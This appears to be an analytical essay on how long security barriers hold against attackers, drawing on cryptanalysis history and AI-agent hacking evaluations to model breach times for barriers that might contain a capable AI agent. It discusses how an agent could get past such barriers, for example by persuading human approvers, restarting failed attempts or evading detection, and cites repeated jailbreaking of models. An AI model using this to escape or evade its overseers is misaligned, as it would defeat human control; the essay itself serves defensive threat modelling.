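The preparation would take more than four trillion times as much work as breaking one key in the usual way. Bernstein and Lange stress that the attack is unrealistic and that users have nothing to worry about. They built it to show that standard definitions of security include the work of running an attack but not the work of finding it. They also show that the advantage disappears if one counts the size of the hardware, including storage for the table, as well as the running time. Preparation also helps more against some barriers than others. In their analysis, it divides the exponent of the work an attack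 takes by 1.5 for elliptic curves, but only by 1.16 for RSA, another widely used system.

Preparing to attack ordinary software can be much easier. Bellovin credits Karger and Schell with observing that an attacker can buy a copy of a system and practise on it at home. In their own exercise, the team studied Multics on computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at an Air Force research centre, although the Air Force wanted the system for users in the Pentagon. An intruder who had done the same could have finished searching for flaws before sitting down at a Pentagon terminal.

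Attackers can also get the results of other people's searches. *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Hunt, 1974) compiled the known flaws in Multics. Hunt gave recipients personally labelled copies and asked them not to reproduce the list, so that programmers could fix the flaws on a schedule rather than in a rush. For anyone with a copy, the search time for those flaws was zero. The schedule made sense only if people without the list would probably take longer to find the flaws than the programmers would take to fix them.

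Karger and Schell, writing a few months later, had little faith in such secrecy. They argued that concealing successful attacks doesn't deter a sophisticated attacker, and that only restricting physical access can protect a system that contains flaws. They and Hunt may both have been right about different attackers, since keeping a list of flaws secret does little against someone who could find them within days, even if it is worthwhile against someone who would need a year.

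### Searches, repairs and alarms

An agent that hasn't prepared and hasn't been told about a flaw has to search for one, and some flaws are much harder to find than others. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, gives the example of Sendmail, a mail program with a long history of security holes. By 2006, its recent holes were complex and not immediately obvious, and some years earlier one researcher had to invent a new type of attack. Christey therefore advises against judging a program's present security by its past number of bugs. He would look at who has audited it, how thoroughly, and how complex the remaining flaws are.

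An illustrative calculation shows how such differences affect the all-or-nothing view. Suppose a barrier has exactly one flaw, and a human team would need between one second and 10¹² seconds (about 32,000 years) to find it. Suppose also that this time is equally likely to fall in each of the 12 factors of ten in that range. As with encryption keys, "at once" means under an hour and "never" means over ten years.

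| Searcher | Under an hour | An hour to ten years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 30% | 41% | 29% |
| Agent 1,000 times as fast | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Agent 1,000,000 times as fast | 80% | 20% | 0% |

An agent a thousand times as fast as the team finds far more flaws within an hour, but it is just as likely as the team to need an intermediate time, between an hour and ten years, because flaws that would take the team centuries take the agent months. Intermediate times become less likely only when the agent is fast enough to find even the hardest flaw within ten years. They disappear completely when it can find the hardest flaw within an hour, which in this example requires it to be almost 300 million times as fast as the team.

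These percentages aren't predictions, because the real distribution of difficulty could be narrower or more uneven, and a barrier with many flaws falls when the agent finds the easiest one. But they show that "sufficiently capable" may mean an enormous advantage in search speed. An agent with better ideas might find a flaw sooner by skipping most of the search.

Repairs can also turn a slow search into a permanent failure. Suppose an agent has about a 10% chance each day of finding a barrier's only flaw, while the owner's programmers have about a 5% chance each day of finding and fixing it. The agent breaches the barrier about two times in three, after about a week on average. Otherwise, the programmers fix the flaw first and the barrier never falls. The survival function levels off at about one third, as the all-or-nothing view predicts, although almost none of the breaches were immediate.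 An observer who looked only after two months could easily mistake this barrier for one that falls at once or never.

Repairs can also make an unbreachable barrier breachable, because any change to a program may introduce a new flaw. A laboratory that wants to keep a proof of correctness valid has to either stop changing the software or redo the proof after each change.

Hardware failures don't fit the all-or-nothing view either. If the part that enforces a memory check fails at random, on average once every five years, an agent that depends on such a failure has to wait for it. Better reasoning doesn't shorten the wait unless the agent finds a way to cause the failure, which would mean the barrier had a usable flaw.

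Bellovin has little confidence that defenders can use any of this time to stop an attack. He says intrusion detection systems often miss attacks, and even when they detect one, they can't react fast enough if it is automated. He sees some hope in software that repairs itself, closing a hole behind the attacker, but this would help only if the repair finished before the attacker got through the next layer. If a layer takes one minute to break, for example, a 30-second repair might trap the attacker between layers.

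A reliable record of a breach can be valuable even if the breach takes no time. Saltzer and Schroeder compare such a record to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but the damage will show, so the owner of a stolen plan can make a new one. They add that this rarely works on computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record.

None of this covers barriers that aren't made of logic. A technician who has to approve every file doesn't follow fixed rules, and may refuse a request on Monday but grant the same one on Thursday because he is tired or because the agent has explained it better. If he wrongly approves one request in a thousand, an agent that makes ten requests a day will wait 100 days on average for a wrongful approval. Requiring a second technician's approval would lengthen the average wait to 100,000 days if the two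 made their mistakes independently, but would hardly lengthen it if the same explanation persuaded both.

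## How well have past estimates of breach time held up?

One of the best-known estimates of a breach time appeared in *Scientific American* in August 1977, in Gardner's *A new kind of cipher*. The article described RSA, an encryption system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had developed. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone can then encrypt a message to the owner, but as far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper has to work out the two primes to read it. Rivest estimated that this would take about 40 quadrillion years for a product of two 63-digit primes. The inventors encrypted a short message with a 129-digit product, now called RSA-129, and offered $100 to the first person to decode it.

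The message stayed secret for 17 years. Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* how about 600 volunteers ran their program on more than 1,600 machines, mostly overnight and at weekends. They found the two primes on 2 April 1994 and used the decoded message as the paper's title.

### Faster machines or better methods?

The enormous improvement in computers between 1977 and 1994 isn't why the estimate failed. Gardner wrote that it assumed the fastest computers of the day, but in his letter to Gardner, which Atkins and colleagues cite, Rivest assumed a far better machine, one that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and reduce the result modulo a third in one nanosecond. Atkins and colleagues thought such a machine might just be feasible in 1994 and rated it at about 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second).

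Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* reports that the volunteers used the equivalent of about 750 ten-mips computers for eight months. That is 7,500 mips in total, 400 times slower than Rivest's imaginary machine.

| Method | Rivest's imaginary machine | The volunteers' computers |
|---|---|---|
| Probably the fastest with a published analysis in 1977 | 4 quadrillion years | 1.6 billion billion years |
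| The one used in 1994 | Less than a day | 8 months |

The 4 quadrillion years is a correction by Atkins and colleagues, who suspect that Rivest miscounted the zeros and got a figure ten times too high. Rivest couldn't remember how he had calculated his original figure. The figure to the right of the corrected one is the 4 quadrillion multiplied by 400.

The estimate was too long by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁶. The possible slip would account for a factor of ten. Better methods account for the rest, since the machines actually used were slower than the estimate assumed. Advances in hardware still affected when the number was factored, because a one-mips computer would have needed 4,000 to 6,000 years even with the 1994 method.

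The estimate was arguably out of date almost as soon as it appeared. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* dates the first of a much faster family of methods to 1975. In 1978, the inventors of RSA published a formula for the running time of a method of this kind. For a 125-digit number, it gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which Rivest's machine would finish in 11 years at one nanosecond per operation. Atkins and colleagues criticise this use of the formula because it ignores a correction whose size is unknown. But even if the result is a thousand times too low, the time would be 11,000 years, far less than the estimated 40 quadrillion.

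Gardner warned that Rivest and his colleagues had no proof that nobody would ever find a fast way to factor such numbers, though they considered it extremely unlikely that anyone would. The estimate gave the breach time for one method, and the main mistake was expecting attackers to keep using that method.

When the factoring method stayed the same, predictions were fairly accurate. Factoring a 116-digit number had taken about 400 mips-years (a mips-year is the work done in a year by a computer running one million instructions per second). From this, researchers predicted 950 mips-years for a 120-digit number, and the actual figure was 825. Extrapolating the same way from 120 digits gave 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, at the low end of the 4,000 to 6,000 used by the volunteers who factored it.

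Forecasts made during the attack were less reliable. The volunteers were collecting partial results that become useful once enough of them fit together. In December 1993, the organisers projected that they would need more than 13 million partial results, but about 8.2 million were enough because the results started fitting together faster than expected. A defender watching the same data would have overestimated the time left.

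More machines would have helped, up to a point. Atkins and colleagues calculated that the roughly 3 million computers then on the internet could in principle have factored the number in three hours, not counting the last stage, which they ran for 45 hours on one highly parallel computer instead of sharing it among the volunteers.

### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE was a candidate for encryption that even quantum computers couldn't break. It was based on SIDH, a protocol from 2011 in which two people each choose a secret route from a public starting curve to another curve, then exchange enough information to arrive at the same secret. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE in 2022, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

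Before Castryck and Decru's attack, SIKE's smallest standard version, SIKEp434, seemed about as hard to break as AES-128, a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key. According to their slides, the best general attack that could run on an ordinary computer took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a large prime. For SIKEp434 that is roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps, or ten trillion years at 10¹² steps a second. NIST, the American standards institute, advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022. A few weeks later, Castryck and Decru's program recovered a SIKEp434 key in about 62 minutes on a single processor core.

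Their attack finds the key a few digits at a time. Bob's secret in SIKEp434 is a number with 137 digits in base 3, so it has about 2²¹⁷ possible values. To let Alice reach the shared secret, Bob publishes the images of certain points on the starting curve. Castryck and Decru realised that a theorem Kani proved in 1997 lets an attacker use these points to test a guess at the first few digits, then move on to the next few. Before this, it had seemed that an attacker could only test a guess at the whole key. The basic version of the attack finds all 137 digits in about 308 tests on average.

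Longer keys still delayed the new attack, but by much less. The largest version, SIKEp751, took 20 hours and 37 minutes to break, 20 times as long as the smallest. Against the old attack, switching from the smallest version to the largest would have multiplied the work by about 10²⁴. Breach time was therefore a smooth function of key length both before and after the discovery, but someone who had switched to the largest version as a precaution would have gained less than a day.

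Even that gain soon disappeared. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) reports that later researchers recovered a SIKEp751 key in 11 seconds.

SIKE fits the all-or-nothing view well if one compares attackers with and without the idea behind the attack. An attacker who has the idea needs an hour, while one who lacks it needs longer than the age of the universe. But cryptographers took 11 years to apply a theorem that was already 14 years old when SIDH appeared. It is hard to say whether the wait could have been much shorter. Two other researchers, Maino and Martindale, were pursuing related ideas at the same time, which suggests that the discovery didn't depend on one person's luck.

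### A cipher that has hardly weakened

By contrast, for more than a decade after AES-128 was selected as a standard, cryptanalysts struggled to improve on attacks against versions that scramble data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) then presented the first attack that recovers the full cipher's key faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, taking about 2¹²⁶·¹ operations.

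This makes the attack less than four times as fast as a full search, so an attacker testing 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 3 trillion years instead of 11 trillion. Later researchers have refined the attack, mainly by reducing the data it needs, but it is still impractical.

The estimate for AES-128 has held up much better than the one for RSA-129, but only in the sense that nobody has publicly refuted it. In 2021, ten years after its invention, SIDH also had a good record against general attacks. AES-128 has been scrutinized for longer and probably far more heavily, which is a reason to trust it more. But its record can't rule out a new idea like the one Castryck and Decru used to break SIDH.

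### An old lock and an old operating system

Physical barriers can fail in the same way. The London locksmith Joseph Bramah patented a lock in 1784 and later displayed one in his shop window, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. No one succeeded until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened it after about 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

The key to a Bramah lock pushes several sliders to different depths, and the lock turns only when all of them are in the right place. Hobbs put pressure on the mechanism and felt which slider was resisting, so he could set them one by one. As with SIKE, the number of combinations didn't matter to an attacker who could test each part separately. But 51 hours is neither "at once" nor "never" by most standards, and with a watchman nearby, the lock would still have provided a useful delay.

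In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely. Anthropic said about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the better measure of effort because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

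Nobody had predicted that the flaw would stay hidden for 27 years, so this isn't a failed estimate like the one for RSA-129. It does show that we can infer little from a flaw's age alone about how hard it is to find. Programmers didn't spend all those years looking at the faulty code, and a $20,000 search might have succeeded much earlier if someone had been able to run it. However, crashing a machine is a lesser feat than taking control of it or escaping from it. One striking find also doesn't show how often similar searches fail.

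### Sixty-nine submissions to NIST

Individual cases like these can't show how often estimates fail. Bernstein tried to measure the failure rate with a pool of ciphers that someone else had chosen in advance. The pool was the 69 complete submissions that NIST published in 2017 for its competition for encryption and signature systems that resist quantum computers. Each submission claimed a level of security. The minimum claim was that breaking the system would be at least as hard as finding an AES-128 key, which NIST estimated would take 2¹⁴³ basic operations.

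By November 2023, cryptanalysts had shown that 33 of the 69 submissions (48%) fell below this minimum. Of the 48 that were still unbroken at the end of the first round, 12 (25%) failed later. NIST selected 28 of those 48 for the second round, and 10 of these (36%) failed. Bernstein considered only the smallest version of each submission and counted it as unbroken whenever the evidence was unclear, so the true failure rates could be higher.

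His tables also indicate how badly the 33 failed. Attackers demonstrated working attacks on 20 of them, while the other 13 have only estimates of what an attack would require.

| Cost of attack | Broken submissions | Time at 10¹² steps a second | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 20 | – | – |
| 2³⁵ to 2⁴³ | 3 | Under 10 seconds | Practically none |
| 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ | 6 | 7 months to 77,000 years | 18 seconds to 4 weeks |
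| 2⁹³ to 2⁹⁷ | 3 | 300 million to 5 billion years | 300 to 5,000 years |
| 2¹²¹ | 1 | 84 quadrillion years | 84 billion years |

The times are rough because a "step" means different things in different attacks, and some attacks need more than computation. For example, the attack on the Picnic signature system that needs the least computation also requires 2⁵⁷ signatures from the victim.

Most of the known failures were close to total. An attack on Edon-K recovered the secret in less than a minute, and one on Rainbow took a laptop 53 hours on average. Working attacks don't always reveal the key. The one on Giophantus distinguished encrypted messages from one another, which was enough to refute its security claim. An ordinary attacker could have quickly defeated 23 of the 33 submissions, including three whose attacks were estimated to take at most 2⁴³ operations. The remaining ten lost much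 of their claimed strength, but breaking them would still have taken a great deal of computation.

Bernstein's data leave out most gradual losses, because he didn't track submissions that became weaker but stayed above the minimum. The data therefore don't show that 70% of all setbacks in cryptography are total. Researchers improved the attacks on lattice-based submissions, a large family, in every year from 2018 to 2023. The designers of Kyber, a member of this family, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ operations, and a later improvement reduced the computation needed for the attacks they had considered almost a thousandfold. Bernstein had to classify Kyber as unbroken because the designers' range includes the minimum of 2¹⁴³.

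The tables also record only how weak each submission had become by the end of 2023, so they don't distinguish a system that lost its strength in five small steps from one that lost it all at once. His count therefore supports the claim that ciphers often fail completely, but it doesn't show whether they usually fail suddenly.

### When the failures came

The dates of the breaks are more informative about breach time as a whole. Cryptanalysts broke 21 of the 69 submissions in the first round, which lasted until January 2019, and another 12 by November 2023. The survival function S(t) therefore fell to 70% by the end of the first round and to 52% by November 2023. Among the submissions that survived the first round, the average hazard rate over those nearly five years was about 6% a year.

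These breach times include the search for an attack, and they vary by years. The all-or-nothing view therefore doesn't fit human attackers well, since many submissions were broken only after a delay. But the delays had little to do with how much computation the designers intended an attack to require. SIKE lasted until 2022 because nobody had thought of applying Kani's theorem, and its longer keys didn't make anyone less likely to think of it.

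The breaks weren't independent either. A single line of research broke LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, which all relied on related mathematics. Layers built from these four systems would have shared a weakness.

### Which cases people remember

RSA-129 and SIKE are famous because their estimates failed so badly. Choosing only such cases would make breach times look unpredictable, and Bernstein's fixed pool partly corrects for this. Even in that pool, more than half of the submissions had no known break after six years. But a pool of new proposals probably contains more weak systems than the ciphers people use every day.

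AES-128 has been stable, but its record is a poor guide to ciphers in general because it was selected as the winner of a competition with 15 entrants. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on those entrants, that cryptanalysts publicly break about a third of such ciphers within 12 months.

How long a system lasts also depends on how much attention it gets from cryptanalysts. Of the 20 unbroken submissions that NIST rejected after the first round, only two have failed since, compared with 10 of the 28 that it kept. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that cryptanalysts may have worked harder on the systems still under consideration. If the second explanation is right, some of the rejected systems have lasted only because few people have attacked them.

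These cases suggest that a defender can predict fairly well what more computing power will do when the method is fixed, as in the 120-digit factorisation. An agent with better ideas may change the method, so the defender also needs to estimate the chance that it will find a new one, which none of these past estimates included. Rivest and his colleagues came closest when they called a fast factoring method extremely unlikely, but that judgment, the most important part of their estimate, turned out to be wrong.

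## What do tests of AI agents show about effort and success?

Researchers can't yet test a superhuman agent, but they can give today's AI agents a fixed target, vary how much computation the agents may use, and count the successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this for hacking. It measures effort mainly in tokens, counting both those the model reads and those it writes.

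### What a larger budget buys

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. Each organization used part of its own private set of hacking tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a test system. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Evaluators had usually set much lower limits because older models tended to get stuck early and did little with extra tokens.

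Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could easily have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. If that trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens. Success is therefore possible at any level of effort, but it becomes less likely per token as an attempt goes on. In this example, an attempt that has failed for 2 million tokens has about a 3% chance of succeeding within the next million, and one that has failed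 for 50 million has about a 0.2% chance.

Part of this decline may occur because the average covers many tasks and agents solve the easy ones first, so the decline doesn't show that any single barrier becomes harder to breach over time.

AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it fell at first as the budget grew, then rose. The same example shows why, if every attempt uses its whole budget:

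| Budget per attempt | Chance of success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1.0% | 116 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 167 million |

If the token budget is very small, almost no attempt gets far enough to succeed, and if it is very large, most of the tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker with 50 million tokens has a 30% chance of success in one long attempt. Splitting the tokens into about 17 short attempts raises that chance to about 76%, if the attempts are independent and the attacker can restart freely. A barrier that allows only one attempt might therefore hinder the attacker more than one that makes each attempt somewhat longer. However, short attempts cannot complete tasks that need more than 10 million tokens.

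Money is unlikely to limit such an attacker much. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at how these curves change as models improve. They plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded within a given number of tokens, which is 1 − S(t) with t in tokens instead of days. For all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking tasks, the curve was still rising at 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more of the tasks, solved them more reliably, and used fewer tokens per solution. Greater capability thus shortened breaches that were already possible and made new ones possible.

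More effort doesn't always help much. On software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it often can in hacking. In the hacking tests, the testers also told the agents whether they had succeeded. A larger budget may help less against a barrier that gives an attacker no sign of progress, such as a password check that doesn't reveal which half was wrong.

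### Ten attempts on one network

AISI has also run agents repeatedly against a single simulated company network, The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agents start with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

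A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These mixed results are evidence against a strict all-or-nothing view, at least for agents of this capability. The target, the model and the token limit were the same in all ten attempts. Under that view, all ten should have succeeded if the network had a route that Mythos Preview could find at once, and otherwise all ten should have failed. The model behaves differently across attempts because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, and an early choice can lead an attempt into a dead end.

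A supporter of the all-or-nothing view could reply that Mythos Preview wasn't "sufficiently capable", but then the view wouldn't apply to the agents that laboratories had at the time. They could also reply that the unsuccessful attempts might have succeeded with more tokens, but those breaches would have taken even longer, which gives little support to the claim that breaches happen "at once".

A better reply is that each attempt was all or nothing, so three found the right path and the other seven never would have. The counts alone can't rule this out. But an attacker who can start again doesn't have to stay on a bad path, so a failure that would be permanent within one attempt only delays the attack. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average and has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten.

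Ten attempts are too few to measure these chances precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally likely to succeed, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. AISI's results therefore don't show that the newer version was twice as likely to succeed.

AISI notes that the networks also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agents suffered no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. A failed attempt only used up tokens. On a defended network, any of the seven failures might have alerted someone who could disconnect the agent and end the attack for good.

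### A hardened network

By the end of 2026, AISI had results from a harder test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network, Zero Energy, with much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI built it with an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

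AISI tested three OpenAI models. Mathur reports the number of successes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security reports the times and costs.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

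The all-or-nothing view fits the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models. Sol was a capable attacker. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that it had the best result on The Last Ones and came close to completing the whole attack. But it failed every time on Zero Energy, while the Astra models never failed.

The times fit the proportional view better than the all-or-nothing view, though only two models succeeded. Neither Astra model broke in immediately, and the better one took about a third as long as the other. Its times also varied on the same target. Engadget reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median. Whether 15 hours counts as "at once" depends on the response deadline. A security team that works around the clock could do a lot in that time, but a company that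 checks its logs on Monday could miss an attack that began on Saturday.

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though they had no login credentials. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The configuration mistake is an example of Bellovin's brittleness, since a single error in one router exposed much of a carefully designed network. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review had missed the mistake.

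Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he also said the attacks would be detectable, but warned that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

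Some evidence suggests that models improve more slowly at evasion than at attacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks and Sol in 94%, but on evasion challenges Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If this pattern holds more widely, alert defenders could delay or stop an agent that would easily get through an unwatched network. But this is one comparison of two models, and the evasion challenges were separate exercises rather than attacks on a network with people defending it. AISI has said it plans tests with active monitoring and real-time response.

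### Task length in human time

People often summarise an agent's abilities with a time horizon, which is easy to mistake for a breach time. A time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if allowed 2.5 million tokens per task.

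AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. To estimate a model's horizon, it looks at how the model's success rate changes with these times and finds the time at which the rate would be 80%. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

This method stops working when a model succeeds at nearly everything. By May 2026, AISI's longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them with the limit, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed it. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon because success rates were too high and no task was hard enough to show where the models would start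 to fail.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, estimates horizons for larger token budgets. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A twentyfold increase in tokens therefore made the horizon about seven times as long, which shows that a horizon depends on the budget as well as the model. The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task AISI had in May, so it probably relies on extrapolation.

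An agent can take a very different amount of time from a human expert on the same task. In its evaluation of GPT-5.5, AISI describes a task that took a human expert about 12 hours and the model about 10 minutes. A laboratory that expected a barrier of this difficulty to hold for half a day would have been wrong by a factor of about 70. Dividing every expert time by 70 wouldn't be safe either, because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for agents.

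Expert time roughly predicts how many tokens an agent needs. AISI compared the two for 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, using the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task from any agent it had data on. Token use rose in proportion to expert time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes an expert ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones, which takes an expert 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens.

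This is some of the best evidence from AI agents for the proportional view, because expert time measures a barrier's difficulty independently of how the agent performs. But individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and the comparison leaves out every task that no agent solved. The comparison can't show whether a harder barrier would take an agent more tokens or stop it completely.

### The chance of failing as tasks get longer

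In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple account of how quickly an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. He later revised it, and he explains both versions in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Both use data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents on software tasks.

In Ord's original model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning it is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate therefore has a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

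In February 2026, Ord concluded that this was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to rise or fall. If T is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The hazard rate is constant when k is 1 and falls during the task when k is below 1. If it falls, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

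For an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives these success rates:

| Expert time for the task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Ord's revision makes a large difference for long tasks. With a constant hazard rate, an agent would need about 1,000 attempts on average to complete a ten-hour task once, but with k at 0.6 it would need about 16, if its attempts were independent. A developer who used the original model to rule out a ten-hour attack could be badly mistaken.

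However, the figures for very long and very short tasks are uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two differ most at these extremes. For example, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times as long on METR's curve as on Hamilton's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull distribution because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he says the data are inconclusive.

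He also points out that k has changed little as models have improved. Progress has mostly lowered the hazard rate by the same factor throughout a task, which stretches the whole curve towards longer tasks. This resembles the proportional view's claim that greater capability rescales breach times, but the times here are how long experts take on different tasks, not how long an agent spends attacking one barrier.

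The hazard rate in Ord's model is the agent's chance of failing at a task, not the barrier's chance of being breached. If the agent's hazard rate declines during a long attack, a breach becomes more likely, whereas a decline in the barrier's hazard rate would make a breach less likely. The k = 0.6 from Hamilton's fit therefore cannot be used to draw a barrier's survival function.

To turn the success rate into a breach time, a defender would also need to know how long each attempt takes and whether the agent can try again. Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon faces a barrier that an expert could break in ten hours, and so has about a 6% chance of success per attempt. If each attempt takes ten minutes, the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, the barrier will last a little over two and a half hours on average. If the defenders notice the first failure and shut the agent down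 for good, there is about a 94% chance it will never get through.

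## Can smooth averages conceal barriers that fall at once or never?

Most measurements of AI agents are averages over many tasks. AISI, for example, found that each doubling of the token budget raised average success across a set of hacking tasks by about the same amount. Such a smooth curve can come from a set of barriers that each fall at once or never, even though it seems to favour the proportional view.

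### A hundred thresholds

Suppose a laboratory has 100 barriers, each with its own capability threshold. An agent at or above the threshold gets through immediately, and an agent below it never does. The thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of capability that runs from 1 to 1,000,000.

| Agent's capability | Barriers broken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 67 |
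| 100,000 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each doubling of capability breaks about five more barriers, so the share broken rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of capability. Raising the number broken from 10 to 90 requires a 63,000-fold increase in capability. Yet each barrier goes from secure to useless in a single step, and none merely delays an attacker.

The straight line is still useful to an owner who doesn't know her barrier's threshold. If her barrier has held against an agent with a capability of 1,000, it is one of the 50 still standing. The next doubling will break five of those, so she should put her chance of losing hers at 10%. The risk rises gradually because she doesn't know the threshold, which doesn't mean that her barrier will give way gradually.

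The thresholds in the example are hidden only when agents with different capabilities are compared. If one agent attacks all 100 barriers, every breach happens at the start and S(t) is flat afterwards. Thresholds of this kind therefore can't explain a single agent continuing to breach barriers for hours or days.

### Many attempts on many tasks

Researchers often let a model try each task many times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability x, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − x)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. If x is 10% for every task, about one task in 200 would remain unsolved after 50 attempts.

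Averages over sets of tasks often improve much more slowly than results on single tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two collections of data. In one, language models attempted 128 mathematical problems, and in the other, attackers repeatedly tried to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests, so the barrier was the model's tendency to refuse. In both, the failure rate on each task fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, while the average usually followed a power law, falling in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power.

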